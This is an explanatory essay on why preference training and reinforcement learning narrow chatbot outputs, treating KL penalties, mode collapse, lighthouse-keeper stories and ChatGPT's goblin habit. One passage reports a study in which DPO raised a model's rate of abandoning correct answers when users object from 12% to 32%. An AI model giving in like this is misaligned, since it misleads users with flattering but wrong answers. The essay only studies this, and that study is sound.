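The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. A developer who lowers β to let the model learn from raters also lowers the reward for variety. Xiao and colleagues blame the second term, which passes the reference model's biases to the trained model.

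Other researchers describe the penalty as a protection against mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be as small as one in a million, which no user would notice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes collapse to maximising average reward, and also treats the penalty as counteracting it.

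Changing β in the running example shows how far these explanations are compatible. With no penalty, the best policy writes only lists, even if only 51% of raters prefer them. Xiao and colleagues prove this themselves, so the penalty cannot be the original source of the collapse. With the 80/20 reference model and 80% of raters preferring lists, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers the share of lists from 99.99998% to 94%. Raising it further brings the share closer to 80% but never below, because the penalty pulls towards the reference model rather than an even split, so even a strong penalty preserves the imbalance that was already there.

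*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), attributes mode collapse to overly strong KL penalties in one place and warns of collapse without any penalty in another. Both can be true, because a strong penalty produces a narrow model if the reference model is already narrow.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that reinforcement learning loses variety because it implicitly minimises a mode-seeking reverse KL, which concentrates the model on parts of its target. For a flexible model, however, the choice of divergence makes no difference at the optimum, as explained earlier. A training run that stops before the optimum might still drop some of the good answers.

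### How close real training comes

A real chatbot is unlikely to write lists exactly 99.9999% of the time, because the last fraction of a percent improves the objective very little. With an even reference model, β = 0.1 and 80% of raters preferring lists, a policy that writes 99% lists has already gained 98.7% of the possible improvement. A policy at 80% lists has gained only about 64%, so training still pushes it strongly away from the raters' own split. Stopping early can leave a model anywhere along this path. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to have used early stopping against such biases, but object that it cannot remove them entirely because the target itself is biased.

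The β that a developer sets may also differ from the one that takes effect. Computing the KL over all possible answers is infeasible, so trainers estimate it from answers the model samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied two common estimates, each used in two ways. The simplest estimate is log(π/π_ref) for the sampled answer. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. If it is added to the training loss instead, the penalty's average gradient is zero, as if β were 0. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics in this second way, training became unstable at several values of β. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, uses the other estimate in the loss. Training was stable with that combination, but it doesn't optimise the intended objective either, so the exponent 1/β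 need not describe its result.

DPO departs from the formula for another reason. Raheja and Pochhi point out that its KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training, which makes overfitting easier.

Trained models show some of the predicted narrowing. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, and it often reused the same name for the doctor. DPO also made a model overconfident on multiple-choice questions compared with the base model. But the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size, since Olmo 3 lost at most 23% of the original variety of meaning at the DPO stage, which is far from total collapse.

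### When the minority should lose

Some concentration is desirable. Suppose one of two answers contains a factual error and 20% of raters miss it. A model trained to match the votes would give the wrong answer one time in five. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the optimum gives it about once in a million. Slocum and colleagues, whose dataset had the 37% disagreement rate mentioned earlier, suggest that such errors are one reason why pushing variety too far lowered quality in their experiments. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, but their more varied alternative, Soft Preference Learning, found more correct solutions on hard problems when many attempts were allowed.

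The formula uses only the share of votes, so it treats the missed error and a taste for prose the same way. The benefit of a small β therefore depends on why raters disagree. In the two datasets where Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for reasons, more disagreements involved format than involved mistakes. With such data, a small β would remove much legitimate dissent along with the noise.

### Exactly equal rewards

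If a list and a prose answer have exactly the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, and the optimum keeps the reference model's odds. An 80/20 split stays at 80/20 for every positive β. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that lowering β therefore never improves the rarer answer's odds against the more common one, so a correct solution that the reference model almost never writes remains almost absent. The same holds under forward KL.

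However, learned rewards are rarely exactly equal. In the earlier example, the raters had no preference between lists and prose, but chance alone typically produced a reward gap of about 0.35. At β = 0.1, a gap of that size in favour of lists makes the 80/20 chatbot nearly certain to use them (99%), while the same gap in favour of prose reduces its use of lists to 11%.

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran a test in which the rewards were equal. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave it one point for either number in the right format and nothing otherwise. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the reference model already favoured. The optimum cannot explain any run that settled on 2, because equal rewards should never change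 which number the reference model favours.

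## How reinforcement learning can favour the commoner of two equally good answers

Nearly all the random-number runs by GX-Chen and colleagues ended on a single number. The formula for the best policy can't explain this because it describes only the end point that the objective specifies, so the explanation must lie in how the policy changes during training.

Chatbot developers mostly use on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has just written. Instruction tuning on the company's fixed file pulls a model that overuses lists back towards 80%. On-policy training has no such file, so if the model starts to write more lists, more of the rewarded answers are lists too.

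More frequent reward doesn't by itself change the ratio between two formats. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are good lists and 10% are good prose, and training raises each probability by an amount proportional to how often that format earns a reward. Both might grow by half, to 60% and 15%, and lists would still be four times as common as prose. The ratio shifts because ordinary training adjusts probabilities only indirectly.

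### The frequency-weighted update

A language model computes an internal score for each option, called a logit and written z, and turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k)

Adding to an option's logit multiplies its probability relative to the other options. If training adds four times as much to the logit for lists as to the logit for prose, lists get a larger multiplier in addition to their larger starting share.

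Sinha, Elango and Liu, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for a model that chooses between a few complete answers, with one logit for each. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. The advantage a_i is the reward for answer i minus the model's current average reward. Each logit then changes at the rate p_i·a_i, where the factor p_i reflects how often the model samples that answer. The ratio between two answers depends only on the difference between their logits, so

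d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

If the two answers are equally good, they have the same advantage a, and the right-hand side becomes a(p_i − p_j). The more common answer therefore gains probability relative to the rarer one when both are better than average, and loses it when both are worse, because a is then negative.

Suppose the company's chatbot gives a correct list 40% of the time, correct prose 10% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. Correct answers earn 1 point and wrong ones earn 0. The average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. The logit for lists rises at a rate of 0.2 and the logit for prose at 0.05, while the logit for wrong answers falls at 0.25.

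Barzdukas and colleagues found that exp(−z), where z is an answer's logit, falls at the same rate for any two answers with equal rewards, so the difference between their values never changes. If each logit starts at log p, exp(−z) is 2.5 for lists and 10 for prose, a difference of 7.5. When the value for lists has fallen to 0.5, the value for prose is 8, and lists are 16 times as common as prose, up from four times at the start.

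The three rates also add up to zero, so the sum of the logits stays constant. This determines how many wrong answers remain at each point.

| Wrong answers | Lists | Prose | Prose as a share of correct answers | Rate at which log(list/prose) grows | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 20% | 0.150 | 0 |
| 13% | 78% | 9% | 11% | 0.090 | 6 |
| 3.6% | 91% | 5.7% | 6% | 0.031 | 18 |
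| 0.9% | 96% | 3.1% | 3% | 0.009 | 61 |

The time units are arbitrary, since they depend on the learning rate. In the second row, prose still makes up 9% of all answers, close to the original 10%, because both formats have gained from the decline in wrong answers, but prose's share of the correct answers has fallen by almost half.

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with two destinations that earned the same reward. A policy could reach one by 35 paths and the other by 7. The reinforcement learning method GRPO found both destinations early in training but eventually went to the one with 35 paths almost every time, despite a bonus for varied behaviour. A style might likewise start out more common because there are more ways of writing it.

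Barzdukas and colleagues used the three-character model described earlier in an experiment close to the three-answer example, although they designed it for another purpose. The most common character, with a share of about 80%, refused questions labelled 2025 or later. The 15% character answered questions labelled up to 2025, and the 5% character answered those labelled up to 2026. The two rarer characters were therefore equally good when the researchers ran reinforcement learning on 2025 questions.

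Starting from 15% and 5%, the equation predicts that the rarer character's share of correct answers would fall from 25% to about 2.5% by the time refusals were down to 1%. The trained model improved on 2025 questions but still did poorly on 2026 questions, which only the 5% character could answer. Training suppressed the 80% character, despite its large initial share, because it earned no reward.

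### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising average reward makes collapse inevitable. They argue that the log-ratio grows at least linearly, and so the ratio grows at least exponentially, whatever the optimisation algorithm, exploration strategy or regularisation.

In the three-answer example, however, the shift from prose to lists slows as wrong answers disappear, because the average reward approaches 1 and the advantage of a correct answer approaches zero. In the last row of the table, the gap between lists and prose is three times what it was at the start, but the log-ratio grows only about a seventeenth as fast as it did then. Prose takes 43 units of time to fall from 6% to 3% of correct answers, and about 180 more to halve again. The ratio of lists to prose grows roughly with the square root of training time.

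Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the worse answers disappear, but left open whether the rarer of several best answers could keep some share. In this example it can't in the long run, because the logits have a constant sum. The logit for wrong answers falls without limit, so another logit must rise without limit. It can't be the one for prose, because exp(−z) for prose never drops below 7.5. So the logit for lists rises without limit and the share of prose approaches zero, though it never reaches zero in a finite training run.

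The argument also depends on one answer being worse than the others. If all three answers earned 1 point, every advantage would be zero and the shares would never change.

The drift also depends on the optimisation algorithm. Natural policy gradient adjusts each step for how strongly a change in the logits alters the probabilities. As Barzdukas and colleagues point out, each logit then rises at a rate equal to its answer's reward, however common the answer is. The logits for lists and prose rise equally, so prose remains 20% of the correct answers until the wrong ones are gone. Since the objective is the same under both methods, the drift must come from combining average reward with ordinary gradient steps on logits. Developers generally train language models with other optimisers, such as AdamW, and many answers share the same parameters, so neither calculation gives the exact speed of change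 in practice.

GRPO changes the speed in a simpler way. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. With large groups, this division scales all three updates equally, so the model passes through the same rows of the table. But the updates shrink less as wrong answers become rare, so each halving of prose then takes about twice as long as the one before, instead of four times as long.

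A KL penalty changes the end point because the best policy then keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers. Once lists are more than four times as common as prose, the penalty pushes the ratio back, and training with exact gradients would eventually return prose to 20% of the correct answers. The equation from Sinha and colleagues omits this push because it covers only the reward. However, GX-Chen and colleagues used a KL penalty and their runs still collapsed, which suggests that exact gradients describe real training poorly.

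### Chance in small groups of answers

Trainers estimate the gradient from a handful of samples. With groups of eight, a common size, and prose at 10% of answers, 43% of groups contain no prose. These groups raise the logit for correct lists but not for prose, unless all the rewards in the group are the same. When a correct prose answer does appear, it gets the same reward as a correct list. Over many groups these effects average out to the drift in the table, but a single run can differ considerably from it.

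Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain why nothing corrects a model's drift toward one of two equally correct formats. If the reward depends only on correctness, a model that writes only lists gets the same maximum reward as one that writes half lists and half prose, provided all the answers are correct. Chance can therefore create an imbalance even where there was none. If the two formats are equally likely, a group of eight answers contains exactly four of each only 27% of the time. The frequency-weighted update then favours whichever format is ahead.

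The researchers confirmed this with a small simulated policy that had three correct outputs and was trained without a KL penalty. GRPO concentrated on one correct output when it was initially more likely than the others. Even when all three were equally likely at the start, the policy still collapsed onto one of them, though which one was arbitrary. The same mechanism could explain why some of the random-number runs by GX-Chen and colleagues settled on 2, although the reference model favoured 1.

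Lochab and colleagues add that an answer's loss becomes irreversible once its probability is far below one divided by the group size (12.5% for groups of eight), because the model then almost never samples it. This is too strong as a general rule. If the model answers in prose 3% of the time, about one in five groups of eight still contains a prose answer, and training runs use thousands of groups.

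Reinforcement learning can also make very rare answers more common if they earn more reward than the alternatives. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained small language models on puzzles that combined two operations on a string of digits. Before reinforcement learning, one version of Gemma 3 1B could perform each operation separately, but with 64 attempts at each puzzle it solved none of the 150 test puzzles and only six of the 2,000 training puzzles. After reinforcement learning, it solved test puzzles 48% of the time. Two other models with the same preparation never improved, apparently because they had no successes to reinforce.

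The 5% character in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues seems to have recovered in the same way. When they continued training on 2026 questions, performance on those questions rose, so the character had probably not disappeared. In both cases, only the rare behaviour earned a reward, whereas prose that is only as good as a list has no such advantage to help it recover.

How long training continues on questions the model can already answer therefore matters a great deal. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that if one of eight attempts is correct, and that is the true success rate, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a correct one. Yet most updates in standard training go to problems with at least one success. These updates can make the model more reliable, but they add almost nothing to the problems it can solve, and they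 keep making its answers less varied. The company's chatbot was right half the time before training began, so the whole decline of prose in the table happened when it could already find a correct answer.

### Three solution formats in competition

In most studies of reinforcement learning, the researchers don't know how often each style appeared in pretraining. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Besides general mathematical text, the pretraining data included up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format:

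- TinyGSM, with solutions written as short Python functions
- OpenMathInstruct1, with code between special markers
- OpenMathInstruct2, with solutions in ordinary language

They then trained the models on school mathematics problems with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. A correct final answer earned 1 point in any format. The 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three collections switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during its first pass through the problems, which was also when its accuracy rose most. By the end of training, however, the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly.

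Other runs show that the more common format does not always take over, although it did here. One small model was trained once on TinyGSM and four times on OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, it used OpenMathInstruct1's format for 62% of its answers and TinyGSM's for 28%, but it still switched to TinyGSM's format afterwards.

The frequency-weighted update allows for this because the formats differed in accuracy, and a small lead in accuracy can outweigh a large lead in frequency. If the other 10% of answers never earned a reward, for example, the 28% format would start gaining on the 62% format with an accuracy only about a tenth higher, such as 22% against 20%. In most of the runs with small models, the winning format was the one that was most accurate after pretraining.

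Accuracy doesn't explain every case either. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the passes over the OpenMathInstruct1 data from four to eight, TinyGSM's format was still more accurate at the start of reinforcement learning, but the model switched to the OpenMathInstruct1 format. It ended up less accurate than the previous model and got worse near the end of training. The initial mix of formats can't explain the difference, because it was similar in both models. The additional pretraining may have made one format easier to improve, but the experiment didn't test this. The equation can't represent such an effect, because it assumes that the average reward for each format stays fixed.

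Model size also changed the outcome. With all three collections in the data, the 1-billion-parameter model moved towards ordinary language, which was initially its least common format and less accurate than TinyGSM's. With TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1, the larger model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, whereas the smaller one had converged on TinyGSM's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at solving problems in ordinary language, while smaller ones rely on simple code.

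The closest thing in these experiments to a choice between equally good answers was the choice between single and double quotation marks. One model had been trained only on TinyGSM, where each Python function begins with a description enclosed in one kind or the other. The choice doesn't affect what the program calculates. The model used both kinds at first but settled on one during reinforcement learning. Frequency and chance could produce this result, but training would also have favoured one kind if the functions that used it happened to be correct more often.

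With PPO, a stronger KL penalty preserved some variety in the model's answers. At a coefficient of 0.001, the small model trained on all three collections answered almost entirely in TinyGSM's format, and removing the penalty gave similar results in other mixtures. At 0.01, the model still gave some answers in ordinary language. Its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same, and the share of problems it could solve in 64 attempts no longer fell.

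With GRPO, the model converged on TinyGSM's format even with the penalty coefficient at 0.01. Zhao and colleagues think this is because their GRPO software adds the penalty to the training loss, while their PPO software subtracts it from the reward. GRPO was also less stable. One run seemed to be settling on ordinary language, then switched to TinyGSM's format as its accuracy briefly collapsed. Repeatedly fine-tuning the original model on deduplicated correct answers instead shifted the formats only mildly.

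### When the share of a style follows the questions

A style can become much more common during reinforcement learning without any frequency-weighted drift. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct two ways of solving arithmetic puzzles in which symbols stood for numbers. Some puzzles gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could work forwards through the operations or backwards from the result, and either method could in principle solve both kinds of puzzle.

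During fine-tuning, the researchers chose the method for each puzzle at random, and the model learned to do the same. It solved 47% of a harder set of puzzles. After reinforcement learning on similarly hard puzzles, it solved 96%, mainly because it had learned to work forwards when asked for the result and backwards when asked for the starting number. It learned this in about 40 training steps. Models that had learned only to work forwards reached 58%, and those that had learned only to work backwards reached 51%.

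The researchers then changed the mix of training puzzles. When 50%, 75% or 90% of them asked for the result, the share of forward reasoning settled at almost exactly the same percentage. Even when forward reasoning became far more common, the model was still matching the method to the puzzle and hadn't developed a general preference. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection, and describe strategy amplification, the rise in a strategy's overall share, as a side effect.

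Models taught only to work forwards solved 97% of the harder result puzzles and 11% of the starting-number puzzles, while models taught only to work backwards solved 12% and 39%. On a mix of 90% result puzzles and 10% starting-number puzzles, working forwards would therefore succeed about 88% of the time and working backwards about 15%. If the model had been forced to use one method for every puzzle, reinforcement learning would have favoured working forwards. Backward reasoning survived because the model could recognise the puzzles where working backwards was more successful.

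Krishnamurthy and colleagues contrast this with the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which a single format became dominant. The results are compatible, since school mathematics problems are fairly similar and one format may have worked best for nearly all of them, whereas the puzzles came in two kinds that needed different methods. But this kind of selection requires a difference in reward. If a list and a paragraph answer the sleep question equally well, the reward favours neither, and the outcome depends on how common each format was at the start, chance and any KL penalty.

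The rise in lists from 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning could therefore have two different causes. Perhaps 90% of the training questions asked for recipes or instructions, and the company's model learned to use lists for those and prose for the rest. Or the model may have drifted towards lists on every kind of question. The company could find out which by comparing the share of lists before and after training for each kind of question, including some for which both formats earn the same reward.

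## Dominant styles that were rare in the training data

The company could guess from its file of 80 lists and 20 prose answers that its chatbot would favour lists. A similar guess would not have predicted two well-known habits of real chatbots, telling stories about lighthouse keepers and mentioning goblins, because neither seems to have been the usual style in the training data.

### Elias and the lighthouse

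In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They gave each model five short requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. They picked 11 core words from the most common names, places and professions, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Of Claude's stories, 56% had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

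The lighthouse was more consistent across the models than the names were. Of the three core names, Gemini used Elias most often, GPT used Mara, and Olmo used Elara. Claude hardly used any of them, but it mentioned lighthouses more often than the other models did.

Human fiction doesn't explain the habit. "Elias" occurs about 900 times as often in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, and only 0.09% of 272,600 amateur stories from Reddit mention a lighthouse.

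Olmo's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the core words. These words were also rare in the pretraining text. Of the 78,958 stories in the data for the later stages, 3,053 (about 3.9%) had a core word. The rate was 3.0% in the instruction-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. More than two-thirds of the core-word stories were in the instruction-tuning data because it had far more stories than the other two datasets.

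Olmo's own stories used "lighthouse" almost 200 times as often as the stories in these later datasets did, and "Elara" about 60 times as often. The researchers chose these words because they were common in the models' output, which made some gap inevitable but is unlikely to account for a factor of 200.

### Whether the model kept only the safest stories

Much of the fiction in Olmo's data is unsuitable for a company's chatbot. Hamilton and Mimno found crude humour, adult content, and fan fiction about cartoons and video games. They conjecture that alignment training leads models to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual material, and so to prefer the safest stories, but leave testing this to future work.

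Avoiding unsafe stories could explain part of the change. But for avoidance alone to raise the share of core-word stories from 3.9% to 88.3%, a model would have to avoid about 99.5% of the other stories, many of which must be harmless. Avoidance also doesn't explain why one model settled on the name Elias and another on Mara, since both names are equally safe.

Cole (2026), in *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, quotes a further explanation that Hamilton emailed to the news site 404 Media. Hamilton traces the style to WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with early versions of ChatGPT. Only 166 of them contain the name "Elias", but he says those are in the familiar lighthouse style. In his account, models trained on WildChat copied the style, and developers then used those models to write new training data. This would help explain why models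 from different companies tell similar stories, but not how 166 conversations in a million gained so much influence in the first place.

### Whether "write a story" has its own majority

The 3.9% figure is a share of all the stories in the later datasets, but a model's output may depend more on the examples that resemble its prompt. Suppose five of the company's 100 answers were replies to people in distress, and four of those were prose. Lists would still make up 80% of the file, but a model that recognised distress would have learned how to respond to it from examples that were mostly prose.

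"Write a story" could have a local majority of this kind. Someone who wants fan fiction usually names the characters, which limits what the model can write. A bare request has no such limits, and the examples that answer such requests may be few and unusual. The 3,053 core-word stories are enough to form a majority in any group of up to about 6,100 stories.

Hamilton and Mimno did not find a group like that, but they sorted the stories by training stage, source and topic, not by the wording of the request. The highest rate in any source was 22.8%, in a set of only 101 stories. The core-word stories were more concentrated in topics of generic fiction but did not dominate any topic. A single source or topic can mix bare requests with detailed ones, so these results don't rule out a local majority. Because the data is public, researchers could settle the question by finding the requests that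 resemble "Write a story" and counting the core words in the answers.

A style may not even need a local majority to dominate, as long as each of its competitors is rarer. Suppose one name appears in 4% of stories and 96 others appear in 1% each. As explained earlier, typicality bias raises these probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If that exponent is 4, the most common name then appears in 73% of the stories.

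Other evidence suggests that local shares are not the whole explanation. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 32-billion-parameter Olmo models the first 40% to 90% of human stories from the *New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a self-publishing website, and had them write the rest. If the models had followed the examples most like each prompt, their continuations should have kept the differences between these sources. By the end of training, the differences in style between sources were more than 90% smaller in the continuations than in the human originals. A detailed prompt therefore did not prevent the models from converging on one way of writing. Li and colleagues measured style in general rather than names or settings, and say that their design cannot show which data or rewards caused the change.

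When Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*) banned the names that models were known to repeat, the models began to repeat new ones, so the repetition does not depend on a few particular names.

### Accepted stories and rejected ones

A style that is rare in the data can also become dominant because training rewards it. In the controlled runs described earlier, for example, a format that made up 28% of a model's answers overtook one that made up 62%.

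The results for Olmo 3 suggest that instruction tuning or preference training made its stories less varied. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that 16 stories from the pretrained model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models, which were trained without either stage, kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. The same training may therefore have made the stories both better and more alike.

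In DPO, the number of accepted stories with a core word is only half of the relevant information. Hamilton and Mimno counted the accepted story in each pair but not the rejected one. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, explain why the rejected answers matter. If one model writes all the accepted answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the data is

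r(y) = log [p_accepted(y)/p_rejected(y)]

DPO makes a style more common if the style appears more often in accepted answers than in rejected ones, even if it is rare in both. The table applies this to core words, treating stories with and without them as the only two options. It assumes that 3% of the model's stories have a core word before DPO and that 8% of accepted stories do, in line with the rates in Olmo's data. The percentages for rejected stories are invented.

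| Rejected stories with a core word | Best policy's share, β = 1 | Best policy's share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 99.998% |
| 6% | 4% | 41% |
| 8% | 3% | 3% |
| 12% | 1.9% | 0.03% |

The same 8% among accepted stories could therefore make core words almost universal or almost absent. These are the outcomes of idealized training, and real runs may not reach them. Still, counting the core words in Olmo's rejected stories would show whether DPO pushed the model towards using those words at all.

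Blank and colleagues demonstrated the effect in Olmo 3 with a different trait, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. The rate of this behavior rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although the data contained no obvious examples of it. In nearly half the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the accepted answer and a much smaller one the rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on new answers from these two models raised the trained model's rate to 35%, and swapping the accepted and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%. Imitating the accepted answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

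The researchers also retrained the model after removing up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible, with little effect. Nobody has reported a similar test for the lighthouse stories, so it is unknown whether the 3,053 stories cause the habit. If the cause is a slight difference between the models that wrote the accepted and rejected answers, deleting every story with a core word might not remove the habit.

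### Goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI gives only relative increases, so it isn't clear how often the words appeared. They were conspicuous, but nothing suggests that most answers contained them.

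Mentions of "goblin" rose again after GPT-5.4, and the company found that most came from "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average non-Nerdy response.

OpenAI then compared answers that its models had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. A model could earn this reward without having seen many goblins in its data, as long as it occasionally produced one that training could reinforce.

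The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins also increased without them, by nearly the same proportion. We would expect this if training had raised a goblin score shared by both settings, because adding the same amount to a logit multiplies the odds by the same factor. If the odds in each setting grew tenfold, for instance, a rate of 1% with the Nerdy instructions would rise to about 9%, and a rate of 0.01% without them would rise to about 0.1%. Mentions would increase in both settings but remain much more common in Nerdy answers.

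OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. Developers then reused some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to mention goblins in ordinary answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits. When answers are reused this way, a high frequency of goblins in the fine-tuning data can be the result of an earlier reward.

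Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how such a habit spreads by fine-tuning small models to say "goblin" under one set of instructions. After training with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that instruction and in about 50% under others. When the training instructions described a playful mentor, the habit was mostly limited to those instructions, with a rate 62 percentage points higher than under others. In general, a habit spread further when the training instructions produced behaviour close to the model's default.

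On this evidence, most goblin mentions should have stayed within a distinctive personality like Nerdy, so the reuse of answers is plausibly part of the explanation. The researchers also found that the habit spread to other instructions if they had first taught it without any special instructions, with the gap between the training instructions and others falling from 63.5 to 4.8 points. But they used supervised training on small models, and the effects of OpenAI's reward may have spread differently.

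An outside test, posted on the forum LessWrong before OpenAI published its explanation, found few mentions of goblins. In *goblin mode 24 hours later*, GPT-5.5 was asked ten times what it would like to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, and it never mentioned them. The author took the results as evidence against reinforcement learning as the cause and leaned towards coding personas instead. But ten answers without a goblin are compatible with a rate as high as one in four, and most of the other prompts asked for a single word, which left no room for a metaphor. The test could also easily have missed a habit that appears only in other settings.

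OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to avoid mentioning creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

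The rise in GPT-5.5 shows that withdrawing the personality was not enough, but it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused answers. To do that, OpenAI would have to train one model without the reward and another without the reused answers, then compare them. Its account includes no such experiment and no results for a model trained after the changes. Outside researchers can't run the comparison because the rewards and training data are not public.

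## How to tell a habit from a learned requirement

Outsiders can test how a finished chatbot behaves even without access to its rewards and training data. Suppose the company's chatbot now writes lists 95% of the time. You can't tell from that figure alone whether lists are a habit (a strong default) or a learned requirement. Four tests can help to separate the two.

| Test | Result that suggests a habit | Result that suggests a requirement |
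|---|---|---|
| Ask for prose | The model writes prose | The model still writes lists |
| Score pairs of answers that differ only in format | Both formats get similar scores | Lists score higher, even when the prompt asks for prose |
| Try tasks for which the training data contained no lists | Lists stay within the familiar tasks | Lists also appear in letters and stories |
| Ask which formats would be good, then sample many answers | The description includes prose, but the samples are nearly all lists | The description leaves out prose, and so do the samples |

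A chatbot might write prose when asked, even though the reward model used to train it still scores lists higher. In that case, the requirement is in the reward model, and more training with it could make the chatbot less flexible.

### Asking for the other style

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve chat models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to use only prose paragraphs. Ten of the models used some markdown without the instruction, and nine of those stopped completely when given it. The tenth, Claude Haiku 3.5, went from 5.4 markdown features per 1,000 words to 0.9. "Habit" describes this use of markdown better than "objective", since a plain instruction was enough to remove all or most of it. Essays are an easy case, though, because people normally write them in prose.

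*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used harder requests that go against the conventions of fine-tuning data. One asked for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without a list or multiple paragraphs. Scores on the English requests for unusual formatting ranged from 16% for a small Qwen3 model to 73% for GPT-5. GPT-4.1, which dropped all its markdown in Freeburg's essays, scored 45%. These scores don't only measure whether models can avoid lists, because an answer in several plain paragraphs would also fail the physique request.

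The same benchmark included requests for code without comments. Comments are standard in training examples, yet the models scored between 62% and 86% on these requests in English, with GPT-4.1 at 83%. A convention can therefore be very common in the training data without preventing models from dropping it when asked.

Reasoning before answering seems to help. The reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 58% on unusual formatting, while the ordinary version scored 22%. Developers train the two versions differently, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

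A model can also fail this test just because its default is extremely strong. Suppose a request for prose multiplies the odds of prose by 1,000. A model that normally writes lists 95% of the time would then write them about 2% of the time. If preference training had raised the odds to a million to one in favor of a list, the model would still write lists 99.9% of the time after the same request. Users wouldn't notice the request's effect on the second model, even though it changed the odds by the same factor in both.

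### ChatGPT's em dashes

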